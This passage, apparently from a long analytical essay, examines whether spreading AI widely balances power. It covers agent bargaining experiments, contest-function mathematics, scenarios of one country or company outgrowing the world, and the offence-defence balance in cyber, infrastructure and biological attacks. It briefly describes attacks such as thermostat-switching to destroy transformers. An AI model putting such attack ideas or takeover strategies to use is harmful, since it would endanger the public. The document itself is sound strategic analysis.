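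That lead is modest, and practice may not explain any of it. Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded, early adopters may differ from later users, and people who found Claude disappointing had probably stopped using it. If practice is the cause, people who start later should be able to catch up.

Countries seem to be starting to use AI at different times. The 20 countries with the highest Claude use per person accounted for 48% of per-person use in February 2026, up from 45% in earlier data. Within the United States, the share of the ten heaviest-using states fell from 40% to 38%. But this convergence had slowed, and at the slower pace the states would need another five to nine years to reach roughly equal use. Anthropic warned in September 2025 that the benefits of AI might concentrate in regions that were already rich, and that this might reverse the recent tendency of poorer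 economies to catch up.

These figures cover one company's products, so they miss people who use others, such as ChatGPT, which has grown quickly in low- and middle-income countries. The difference in use is separate from the difference in results that Otis and colleagues found, but one could contribute to the other. If people learn to use AI well by using it, a country that starts late will have fewer skilled users for some time.

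### When agents act and bargain for people

Most of these studies are about people using a tool. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) doubt that the levelling will last when people move to agents that carry out whole workflows. They define agentic inequality as differences in power and outcomes that arise because some people have no agents, worse agents or fewer agents than others. They argue that a person with many agents is more like the head of a workforce than the owner of a better tool. Agents will also deal directly with other people's agents, so one user's advantage can become another's loss.

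Agents might shift the advantage from the skilled to the rich rather than make users more equal. If an agent does everything, its user's skill hardly matters, and Sharp and colleagues expect technical skill to become less important as people learn to delegate in ordinary language. But agents cost money to run, and Sharp and colleagues expect most people to have only basic ones, with access to the most valuable uses remaining unequal because better planning, more tools and large groups of agents will have higher prices.

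Adding agents helps less than the multiplication example suggests. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which very similar agents duplicated one another's work and the benefit of adding more fell sharply. If 20 agents did only as much as eight working separately, the stronger user in the example would produce 32 instead of 80, but would still be 16 times as productive as the weaker user. Some of the same research found that several cheap agents with different tools and roles can sometimes beat a single advanced one, which helps people with less money.

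*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents bargained over real belongings for 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Each employee got a budget of $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted offers and haggled without consulting them. The researchers ran four copies of the market. In two copies, Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

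In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four markets, the same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus was the seller and cost $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. The median price was $12, so these were large differences. In one case Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Telling the agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

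The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had represented them, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce.

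This was a small pilot among volunteers who worked for the company that made both models. Nobody lost money to a better agent, because the employees exchanged their goods according to the results of one of the markets where everyone had Opus. Still, the finding about fairness counts against the diffusion reply, because competition between suppliers helps people with bad agents only if they realise they should switch.

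*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) interprets the early evidence as showing predictable losses for whoever has the weaker agent. It reports two proposed remedies, a guaranteed basic service and credentials that would let an agent deal only with agents of similar ability, and expects neither to be easy. Credentials might work in a market for used bicycles, where the seller can wait for another buyer, but they would do little for a patient in a dispute with the only insurer that covers her. The paper also argues that agents could greatly reduce another kind of inequality, the power online platforms have over their users.

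### What the tool does not supply

Suppose the tenant with the free AI lawyer wants to fight a rent increase, and her landlord is a company with 5,000 flats that uses the same model. Neither side has the better AI, but the company has many other advantages.

The landlord has more money for computing than the tenant. Providers usually charge by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that conversations about work typical of the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as conversations about work typical of the worst-paid third. Conversations about building an app used more than three times as many as the median conversation. This doesn't prove that spending more buys a better result, since difficult work may need more text. But the landlord can afford to have several AI agents research the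 case, argue the tenant's side and check each other's drafts for weaknesses, while the tenant may run out of free messages halfway through.

The landlord also has records of every earlier dispute, including what persuaded tenants to give in, while the tenant has only her lease and some emails. Many tools are only as useful as the information their users can give them. In follow-up surveys by Noy and Zhang, about a third of people who didn't use ChatGPT at work said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their particular customers or products. Large firms can supply that information from their own data, and Sharp and colleagues describe how this advantage could keep growing, as better agents attract more customers, who bring more data.

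Large firms also have staff who can connect the model to the firm's files, check its drafts and act on them. A landlord with three flats may have no such staff, and so might be hardly better placed than the tenant. Having such staff may be one reason large firms have tended to adopt AI first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite studies of American and OECD data in which adoption was concentrated among larger, younger and more productive firms, though those studies predate today's AI agents.

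AI tools don't change the tenant's legal position. An AI system can write her an excellent appeal, but she can't use it if the law gives her no right to appeal. The company owns the flat and may be able to refuse to renew the lease, and having the same software doesn't give her similar power over the company.

Even so, the tenant may be much better off than before. Without help, she might have paid the rent increase because she didn't know she could challenge it. In a dispute like that, even a basic tool could decide the outcome, because she only needs to send a competent letter before the deadline. Sharp and colleagues see similar promise in public agents that fill in forms and claim benefits for people who would otherwise miss out. The diffusion reply is strongest in cases like these, where people lose because they never take part, and much weaker once both sides are contesting the dispute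 and the landlord starts to spend money on it.

### From productivity to power

The evidence that AI tools narrow the gaps between people concerns productivity. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted problems solved per hour, Noy and Zhang measured how long tasks took and how the work was graded, and Cruces and colleagues scored a business exercise. None of these measures shows whether a person can get their way when someone opposes them.

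Greater productivity can even leave a worker with less power. If a support worker becomes 30% faster and her company expects more work for the same pay, the company keeps the gain. Her most skilled colleague may be worse off, because he is easier to replace now that a newcomer with the assistant can do much of what he does. The staff would then be more equal with one another, but their employer would have more power over all of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or on whom the software company later hired, so it is unknown whether this happened there. They say that firms might respond by hiring more novices or by building AI that replaces the workers altogether.

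The Kenyan trial comes a little closer to measuring power, because profit gives an owner money to hire, expand or outlast a competitor. But it tracked the businesses for only two months, and higher profits don't show that the stronger owners took customers from the weaker ones. The bargaining experiment comes closest, since each extra dollar for a seller was a dollar less for the buyer. But both sides wanted a deal, and either could have walked away. None of these studies gave the same tool to opponents with unequal resources in a dispute neither could leave, then recorded who won.

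## When a small lead decides a contest

Equal tools never make people exactly equal, so a balance of power has to survive small leads. It can if a small lead only slightly improves the chance of winning and doesn't grow into a large one. No experiment has tested this for people with AI, but economists have long studied how a lead in strength affects the result of a contest. Their main tool is the contest function, a formula that turns rivals' strengths into their chances of winning or shares of a prize.

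### From strength to success

The best-known contest function comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who was studying how people spend money to win favours from governments. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that the same idea covers wars, election campaigns, strikes, lawsuits and even rivalry between siblings. To find a side's chance of winning, raise its strength to the power m and divide by the sum of every side's strength raised to the same power:

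chance of side 1 = S₁^m / (S₁^m + S₂^m + … + Sₙ^m)

The number m is the decisiveness of the contest, or how strongly a lead in strength becomes a lead in results. Suppose one actor has a strength of 2 and nine separate rivals have a strength of 1 each.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of the stronger actor | Chance of each rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 9% |
| 3 | 47% | 6% |
| 5 | 78% | 2% |

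When m is 1, each side's chance equals its share of the total strength, so the stronger actor, with 2 of the 11 units, wins 18% of the time. When m is 5, doubling an actor's strength multiplies its weight in the formula by 32, which is more than three times the weight of all nine rivals put together. (The rivals here fight separately, and the result would be very different if they could combine.)

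Smaller leads matter much less. If two rivals have strengths of 1.1 and 1, the stronger wins 52% of the time when decisiveness (m) is 1 and 62% when it is 5. A 10% lead gives a 90% chance of winning only when m reaches about 23. So the diffusion reply can hold even when contests are fairly decisive, as long as leads stay small.

### Ratios and differences

In Tullock's formula, only the ratio between the strengths matters. Hirshleifer argued that economists had ignored an equally interesting family of formulas in which the difference matters instead. For two sides, the basic version is:

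chance of side 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(k(S₂ − S₁)))

Here e is about 2.718, and k plays the same role as m in the ratio form. With more than two sides, each side's chance of winning is its own e^(kS) divided by the sum of e^(kS) across all sides.

The choice of formula matters a great deal if AI makes everyone stronger. Take the same ten actors and set k at 1, which gives the leader a 23% chance in the difference form. Suppose AI makes all ten five times as strong, so that the leader has 10 and the rivals have 5 each. The leader's chance stays the same in the ratio form, because 10 to 5 is the same ratio as 2 to 1, but it rises to 94% in the difference form, because the gap has grown from 1 to 5. If AI instead adds 5 to everyone's strength, the leader's chance stays at 23% in the difference form and falls from 18% to 11% in the ratio form with m at 1. So a tool that strengthens everyone by the same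 proportion can still help the leader win if the contest depends on the size of the gap.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit a battle on open ground, where both sides are fully informed and their weapons stay effective throughout. The difference form fits better when losers have refuges, information is poor and winners get tired or distracted. Then a side that doesn't fight at all can still keep something, because finding and carrying off everything of value takes effort. In the ratio form, a side that makes no effort loses everything to any opponent who makes some.

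The ratio form can never produce a stable peace. If nobody arms, the first side to make even the smallest effort wins the whole prize, so some side always arms. In the difference form, a small effort brings only a small gain, so peace can last if the prize is modest and k is low.

Under the difference form, one side may also choose not to compete. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and k is 0.04. The side that values the prize more spends about 66, and the other does best by spending nothing and accepting 6.7% of the prize. A company defending its main source of profit and a regulator with fifty other cases could easily be in this position, even if their AI tools were identical.

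### How the weaker side can catch up

So far the strengths have been fixed, but people also choose how hard to fight. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) observed that poorer or smaller contenders often gain on richer or larger ones, because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into the fight. He thought this helped to explain why political systems redistribute income from the rich to the poor. The richer side gains ground only when decisiveness is high enough.

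*The Paradox of Power* (Heley, 2022) sets out the equations of Hirshleifer's model. Each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. Everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool, which they split according to Tullock's formula, with the effort each puts into fighting as its strength.

Suppose the richer side has 200 units of resources and the poorer side has 100, the two sides' production simply adds up, and m is 1. Each side then does best to put 75 into fighting. At that point, one more unit of fighting would gain either side about half a unit through a larger share of the pool, but it would lose the same amount because the pool would be one unit smaller. The poorer side has committed three quarters of its resources and produces 25, while the richer side has committed three eighths and produces 125. Because they fight equally hard, they split the pool of 150 evenly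 and get 75 each. The richer side ends up no better off than the poorer one despite starting with twice as much, and the two sides produce half of what they could have produced without fighting.

If m is 5, the poorer side puts in all of its 100 and would put in more if it could. The richer side puts in about 119 and takes 71% of the pool, which has shrunk to about 81. The richer side started with twice the resources of the poorer side and ends with about 2.4 times its income. With these starting resources, the richer side's lead grows once m passes about 4.3.

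The paradox also requires the weaker side to have enough to spend on the fight. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* cover a simpler case, in which two nations with m at 1 fight over something outside their borders that is worth, say, 100. If both have at least 25 to spend, each spends 25, wins half the time and comes out 25 ahead on average, however much richer one of them is. If one nation has only 9, it spends all of it and the richer nation spends 21. On average, the poorer nation then comes out 21 ahead and the richer one 49. If neither has 25 to spend, both spend everything they have, and their gains are proportional to their resources.

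Hirshleifer's paradox supports the diffusion reply because it implies that people don't need equal resources to compete effectively. A tenant with evenings to spare may put more work into her case than a landlord's lawyer who has forty others. Cheap AI could also make a serious fight affordable for more people. But it does little for someone whose opponent has many times that person's wealth at stake, because the opponent will find it worthwhile to outspend them.

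### Balance without a ruler

The diffusion reply depends on many actors with AI restraining one another without anyone in charge. Hirshleifer (1995) gives an economic model of such a system in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, defining anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. An order can emerge as each participant balances work against fighting, so he did not regard anarchy as chaos. But he thought this order was fragile and could collapse into a formless state, which he called amorphy, or into something more organised, such as a hierarchy.

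Anarchy lasts only if fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, which requires low decisiveness, and everyone's income stays above the minimum they need to survive. The two conditions are connected because greater decisiveness can push a side's income below that minimum. In the example of the two unequal sides, when m rose from 1 to 5, the poorer side's income fell from 75 to about 24, partly because it got a smaller share and partly because both sides had put so much into fighting. If it needed 30 to survive, the more decisive contest would eliminate it. For a small firm, a newspaper or an opposition party, the equivalent would be running out of money while its rivals carried on.

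Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, uses the difference form to study what happens when contenders can accumulate power and pass it on. Closely matched rivals push each other to gain power and so stay level, which Papazyan calls the Red Queen effect. A contender who has fallen far behind has less reason to try (the discouragement effect). Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson had earlier found that competition between a state and its citizens could keep the two in balance. But Papazyan finds that past a certain number of contenders, equality always becomes unstable, and only strong dictatorships and sufficiently concentrated oligarchies last.

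The difference form suggests a reason. Between two rivals, a small gain in strength raises either side's chance of winning by the same amount, no matter who is ahead. Among the ten actors in the earlier example, the same gain raises the leader's chance more than twice as much as it would raise a rival's, so the leader has the most to gain from getting stronger.

This result is a problem for the diffusion reply, which relies on a great many independent users of AI. But Papazyan's theorem assumes that no outsider intervenes to check the contenders' power, and it depends on the difference form, which doesn't fit every contest.

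A laboratory experiment gives some support to the idea that the rules matter. In *Ruling the Roost*, groups of six people competed repeatedly for power and prizes. When the rules allowed patronage, early winners tended to keep winning. On average, the top player took almost half of the prizes and the bottom player 2%. Without patronage, the top player took 20% and the bottom player 13%, close to an equal share of about 17%. Even with patronage, the outcome was less unequal than theory predicted, perhaps because people pursue an advantage less relentlessly than the players in a model.

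### When leads grow

When two rivals grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader's percentage lead stays the same. If they start at 110 and 100 and both grow by 20% a year, they reach about 681 and 619 after ten years, and the leader is still 10% ahead. The leader's chance of winning stays the same in the ratio form but rises in the difference form, because the gap has widened from 10 to 62.

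Leads behave differently under increasing returns, the case in which more capability makes it easier to gain still more. Suppose that the speed at which an actor's capability C grows is equal to the square of C:

dC/dt = C²

An actor with twice the capability then gains four times as much in the same time, so its percentage growth rate is twice as high. To solve the equation, look at 1/C. Its rate of change is −(1/C²) × dC/dt, which is −1, so 1/C falls by one unit for each unit of time. If C₀ is the starting capability, then:

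1/C = 1/C₀ − t, and therefore C = C₀ / (1 − C₀t)

Give the leader a starting capability of 1.1 and the follower a starting capability of 1.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 to 1 |

The leader's curve goes to infinity at time 1/1.1 (about 0.909), when the follower has only reached 11. For most of that time the lead hardly seems to change, and an observer at time 0.5 could reasonably conclude that the two were keeping pace.

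No real process reaches infinity. AI systems need chips and electricity, factories take time to build, and some experiments can't be hurried. The equation must therefore stop being accurate before 0.909, and nobody knows how long before. If it fails at 0.5, the lead will have barely changed by then.

A limit also lets the follower catch up. Suppose both actors have to stop at 100, and the leader takes ten years to get there. The follower is then at about 10, and with a ten-to-one lead, the leader would win a contest 91% of the time even if m were only 1. But the follower will reach 100 only about a year later, so the lead matters most if the leader can use that year to do something its rival can't undo.

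The square is also just one possibility. Leads grow if the speed of growth rises more than proportionally with capability, and shrink if it rises less than proportionally. The mathematics doesn't show whether progress in AI research now speeds up further progress enough to produce increasing returns.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same curve to national economies. Today a country can't quickly turn its output into more workers. If AI could do all mental and physical work, a country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, and growth would keep speeding up. A country with an early lead might eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output, which would let it dominate other countries without attacking them or breaking international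 norms.

Forethought describes its conclusions as speculative and lightly held. It notes that most economists don't expect such AI to speed up growth significantly. It also sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader, a large omission for anyone interested in power.

The first difficulty Forethought considers is trade. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the countries that produce the other three quarters traded with one another, they would form the larger economy and outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks an AI leader could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold around the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce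 more than half.

No country is self-sufficient, either. Making advanced chips takes many steps in many countries, and a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third of what it was. Forethought thinks a country that was about to grow extremely fast might accept that loss, or might separate from its trading partners gradually. It might even be strong enough to negotiate terms that let it keep trading and still pull ahead.

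Forethought finds the spread of technology much harder to dismiss. Followers can copy what a leader has to discover, which is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. Just by announcing its o1 model, OpenAI made similar systems easier to build. A company that sells access to its AI through an API lets foreign developers train their own models on its output. The machines and factory workers that AI would direct are also mostly outside the United States, so if an American AI system showed a German factory how to make better robots, those robots would be in Germany.

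Forethought concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. American companies would resist because they would lose foreign customers. The effort is more likely to come from a group that had seized power in a coup, or from an alliance that wanted to leave authoritarian countries behind. Export controls on AI chips are a step toward such an effort.

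Suppose 100 people have equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought doubts that such caution would protect anyone from a single country, whose government could stop its own regions from breaking away, or from an alliance with a strong common ideology.

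A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to take resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever first claimed the rest would be very hard to catch. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of the world's output could take much more than 60% of the resources in space.

A single company would have more trouble. In Forethought's example, the company has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machinery and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To get ahead, it would have to double its capital every month for nine months, but Forethought estimates that soon after AI reaches human level, doubling would take about a year. According to a later note, the company scenario is more plausible than that estimate suggests, because AI might improve a great deal before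 the company started building.

The main criticism of Forethought's argument is that it underestimates the leader. In the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter argues that technology would stop leaking once AI systems had replaced human researchers, because no human would know the secrets and a foreign government couldn't plant a spy in a workforce made of software. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed an extremely strict embargo. Those are demanding conditions, since other governments would have strong reasons to attack it and to impose an embargo.

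The disagreement matters for the diffusion reply because, on either view, the spread of technology restrains a leader. Open weights and widely sold AI services help technology spread, so they may do more good by letting rivals copy the leader than by giving each person an assistant. But a balance that depends on copying lasts only as long as the leader can't or won't prevent the copying. The American government made a small attempt to prevent it with an order that cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 for 19 days.

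### How decisive real contests are

Nobody has a reliable table of m for real contests. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya find that economists can derive the ratio form from four kinds of theoretical foundation, which makes it a reasonable choice but doesn't give the value of m. Measuring m is difficult because it's easier to see who won than how strong each side was or how hard it tried. People also choose which disputes to fight. Litigants with hopeless cases tend to settle, for example, so the cases that reach a courtroom are closer than disputes in general. The comparisons that follow therefore rest mostly on how each contest works.

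How much a small lead matters varies widely between markets. A hairdresser who is 10% better than the one across town won't take all the customers, because people also care about distance, price and habit. A slightly better messaging app might, if everyone wants to be where their friends are and the company can serve another million people at little cost. A small lead seems to matter little in bargaining over a single sale. In Anthropic's office market, people with the weaker agent still made deals, and typically lost a few dollars rather than the whole value of the item.

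In elections, the voting system can turn a contest with low decisiveness into one with high decisiveness. A party with a 10% better campaign doesn't win every vote, since many voters have already made up their minds. But a presidential candidate who wins by one vote gets the whole office. Under the cube law, an old rule of thumb for two-party elections in Britain, the ratio of seats was roughly the cube of the ratio of votes. That is Tullock's formula with m at 3, and it would give a party with 52% of the votes about 56% of the seats. The rule fitted later elections less well, but it shows how a small lead in votes can become a larger lead in seats without the winner taking them all. Under proportional representation m is close to 1, so a slightly better AI campaign would win only slightly more seats.

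In cyber conflict, a small lead probably matters a lot in each encounter but less in the conflict as a whole. If an attacker and a defender both discover the same flaw, an hour's lead may decide whether the defender repairs it in time. But breaking into one hospital doesn't give the attacker access to all the others, because hospitals run different software and keep their own backups. If everyone came to rely on the same few AI systems, a single flaw could expose many targets at once, and a small lead in finding it would matter much more.

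Hirshleifer thought war was highly decisive, and quoted the saying that "God is on the side of the larger battalions". He argued that an army gains most when it grows from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger. He cited T. N. Dupuy's study of battles between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, which generally found the largest gains near equal strength, with a small shift that Dupuy attributed to German units being more effective. In Frederick Lanchester's classic equations, the larger force is certain to win, after an adjustment for fighting quality. Tullock's formula gives the same result as m goes to infinity.

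Wars are often less decisive than this because beaten forces can retreat to mountains or across water, and because occupying armies get tired. AI could weaken these protections. Drones might search every valley, and autonomous weapons don't tire or lose morale in a long campaign. AI might also help the weaker side hide or set up decoys, so it's uncertain whether it would make wars more decisive overall. But if a resistance movement now survives because its enemy can't search everywhere, its AI tools would have to make up for the loss of that protection before they gave it any advantage.

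## Whether attack or defence gains more from AI

Supporters of distributing AI widely hope that technology can help ordinary people defend themselves, much as mountains and seas help the weaker side in a war by making ground easier to hold than to take. But wide distribution also arms those who might attack them, so whether technology can protect them depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to stop the attack.

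### An idea from the study of war

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with starting the theory of the offence-defence balance in 1978. Jervis wanted to explain why states that only want to be safe still come into conflict. When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbours may feel threatened and arm too, which is known as the security dilemma. The dilemma gets worse when attack is easy, because every state has more to fear and more reason to strike first. When defence is easy, a state can protect itself without making its neighbours much less safe.

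Governments can badly misjudge the balance between attack and defence. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) mentions a common explanation that the European powers failed to foresee how long and deadly the First World War would be because they had not noticed how far machine guns and barbed wire favoured the defender.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* gives a reason to doubt that every shift towards defence is good. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must pay for large arsenals to deter each other and any wars are big. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. If the same holds outside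 the model, defensive technology that only reduced attack's advantage from very large to moderate could leave people worse off.

### What the balance measures

The usual measure of the balance between attack and defence is a ratio of costs. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million to defeat a $1 million defence, the balance is 3 to 1. An old rule of thumb for land invasions is also 3 to 1, with three attacking troops needed for each defender. Many people believe that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, but Lohn notes that cost estimates for an offensive operation differ by a factor of about a million.

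Another measure is how well the attacker can expect to do at a fixed ratio of spending. An example is how often a criminal gang would break into a hospital's network if the two had equal budgets. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this complements the cost ratio. It also allows for partial success, since a gang might steal some patients' records but not others.

Neither number measures how much damage an attack does. Defacing a website is cheap and often works, but the owner can restore the page the same afternoon. An attempt to engineer a pathogen might be expensive and nearly always fail, yet one success could kill millions of people. Defence also imposes burdens that don't appear in a security budget. Lohn's example is having to remember thirty passwords, an inconvenience people put up with because attack is easier than they would like.

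Cost ratios can also mislead, because a government may spend ten times as much as its target if it wants the result badly enough. Slayton argues in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* that any measurement has to include the value of an operation to both sides.

### The balance depends on who is fighting

Rebecca Slayton, who studies the politics of technology, thinks it makes no sense to ask whether cyberspace as a whole favours attack. She argues in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) that a balance between attack and defence exists only for a specific operation with a specific goal, between adversaries with particular skills. She concedes that large, complicated systems have more flaws than defenders can easily find. But defenders have complete access to their own systems, and well-run organisations check their software before release, keep scanning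 it and install updates. She thinks poor management caused most failures of cyber defence up to 2017.

Her main case is Stuxnet, the computer worm with which the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. She estimates that it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it set the nuclear programme back by less than three months. Besides breaking into the computers, the attackers had to know how Iran's engineers controlled the pressure in their centrifuges. Engineers pass on much of that knowledge in person rather than in writing, so obtaining it took expensive and risky espionage.

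Slayton found that skilled labour made up most of the cost of both attack and defence. AI can now do some of that work, so her comparison of costs may not hold for a similar operation today. Her point about organisations is more likely to last. Suppose a bank and a rural clinic receive the same AI security agent, and it finds twenty flaws in each of their networks. The bank's engineers test the repairs and install them overnight. The clinic has one part-time technician and a scanner whose old software staff are afraid to change, so it knows about its flaws but struggles to fix them, and an attacker can find the same ones.

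Researchers call places like the clinic trailing-edge organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski write that AI has strengthened the attackers these organisations face, but that the organisations can't make use of AI defences themselves. They extend the point to countries. Giving everyone the same defensive tool would therefore protect some organisations and countries less than others.

### Guards, gates and gaps

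AI makes both attackers and defenders more capable, but the two effects may not cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe examine how the balance shifts when both sides increase their investment in the same proportion, and find that the change often favours attackers at first and defenders later.

Their model of a ground invasion applies equally well to a fence with ten gates. Suppose each side can fit at most ten people at any gate, and one guard can stop two intruders because holding a gate is easier than rushing it. The guards don't know where the intruders will come, so they spread out evenly. The intruders concentrate on as few gates as possible. The table shows what happens when the two sides have equal numbers.

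| People on each side | Guards at each gate | Gates attacked | Intruders who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 30 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 40 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With ten people on each side, all ten intruders rush one gate, where a single guard stops two of them. If both sides double their numbers, the intruders can fill two gates, and more of them get through. But only ten intruders fit at a gate, while the number of guards at every gate keeps growing. Once each gate has five guards, they can stop all ten, and no one would get in even if the attacker had a thousand people.

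The choice of measure matters too. The number of intruders who get through rises and then falls, but the share falls at every step, from 80% to zero. If each intruder can steal only one bicycle, the owner may care most about the share. If it takes ten intruders to carry away the safe, the first increase in numbers creates the danger and later increases remove it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, which France built to fortify part of its eastern border. The line didn't cover the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited this gap when it invaded in 1940. If France and Germany had both spent twice as much, France might have been considerably safer.

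The same thing can happen with software. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider zero days, which are flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. If a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender independently finds D, then:

expected zero days = A × (N − D) / N

In a system with ten flaws, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days (flaws that only the attacker has found) if each side finds one flaw, 2.5 if each finds five, and 0.9 again if each finds nine. If both sides find all ten, the attacker has none. Better AI tools help both sides find more flaws, so they could make software less safe for a while before they make it safer.

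Sharing the same tools might shorten the dangerous period. Two copies of one AI model may find the same flaws, whereas two people searching in their own ways tend to find different ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that such overlap favours the defender. This supports the case for giving everyone AI tools, because defenders can anticipate what a tool will find if everyone has it.

But their model leaves out two things that would hurt the defender. It assumes nobody adds new flaws during the search, whereas programmers with AI can now write enormous amounts of new code. It also assumes a flaw is harmless once the defender knows about it, which is true for the bank in the earlier example but not for the clinic.

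The shift towards defence also requires defenders to be able to cover every point of attack. Missile defence may never achieve this. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping the missile it is aimed at, and every missile that gets past hits the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors will produce two hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred will produce twenty. To make hits fall as both sides add weapons, the defender would need a solid wall of interceptors, which would probably get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones have a better chance, since they could hover around the ship, coordinate and fight several attackers in turn.

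Defenders also have to make the investment. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is not very reassuring if companies don't spend more on cyber defence. In the fence example, if the intruders grow from ten to fifty while the guards stay at ten, forty get through.

### The case that AI favours attackers

Some attacks in biology and on critical infrastructure may be impossible to defend against. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI often favours attackers in both fields. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) A cure for an engineered pathogen takes a long time to develop, and the pathogen spreads in the meantime. Many natural viruses still have no cure after decades of research.

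A stronger model might not protect the defender either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker one. If so, a government laboratory with the best AI could fail to counter an attack by a group using last year's open-weight model.

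Power grids and water plants may run software with known flaws for years or even decades, a problem Hendrycks and colleagues call patch lag. This can happen because the plants and grids can't shut down for repairs, other equipment depends on the old version, or the company that wrote the software has closed. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated programs, such as the Chrome browser, are much easier to defend.

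They disagree with Slayton about how hard it is to cause physical damage. They describe an attack that switches digital thermostats on and off every few minutes until the power surges burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. Slayton's account of Stuxnet suggests that such an attack would need detailed knowledge of the particular grid. The disagreement is partly about whether AI can supply that knowledge to people who have never worked in a power station. The attacker's aim also matters, since blacking out a city may take less precision than secretly damaging centrifuges.

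Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that people should distribute a technology widely if it has both civilian and military uses and favours defence, but should not distribute one that favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. This rule doesn't require a view about AI in general. It would support giving everyone a tool that repairs web browsers while restricting one that designs viruses.

Older arguments about publishing information are similar. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) cites the legal scholar Peter Swire on the difference between software and land mines. Publishing a program's code can help defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and outsiders can help to repair them. If an army published a map of its minefields, it would learn little in return and its enemy could use the map to avoid the mines.

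The rule is sensible but hard to apply to a general-purpose AI model, because the same model can serve both attack and defence. Its skill at reading code, for example, can help to repair Chrome or to attack a water plant. Developers can try to block the dangerous uses, but users of open weights can remove the blocks. It is also unclear how the rule applies to a tool that favours attack but does limited damage, such as one that writes convincing scam emails. And if the most dangerous models go only to approved laboratories, whoever chooses the laboratories gains some of the power that wide distribution was supposed to disperse.

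### What remains uncertain

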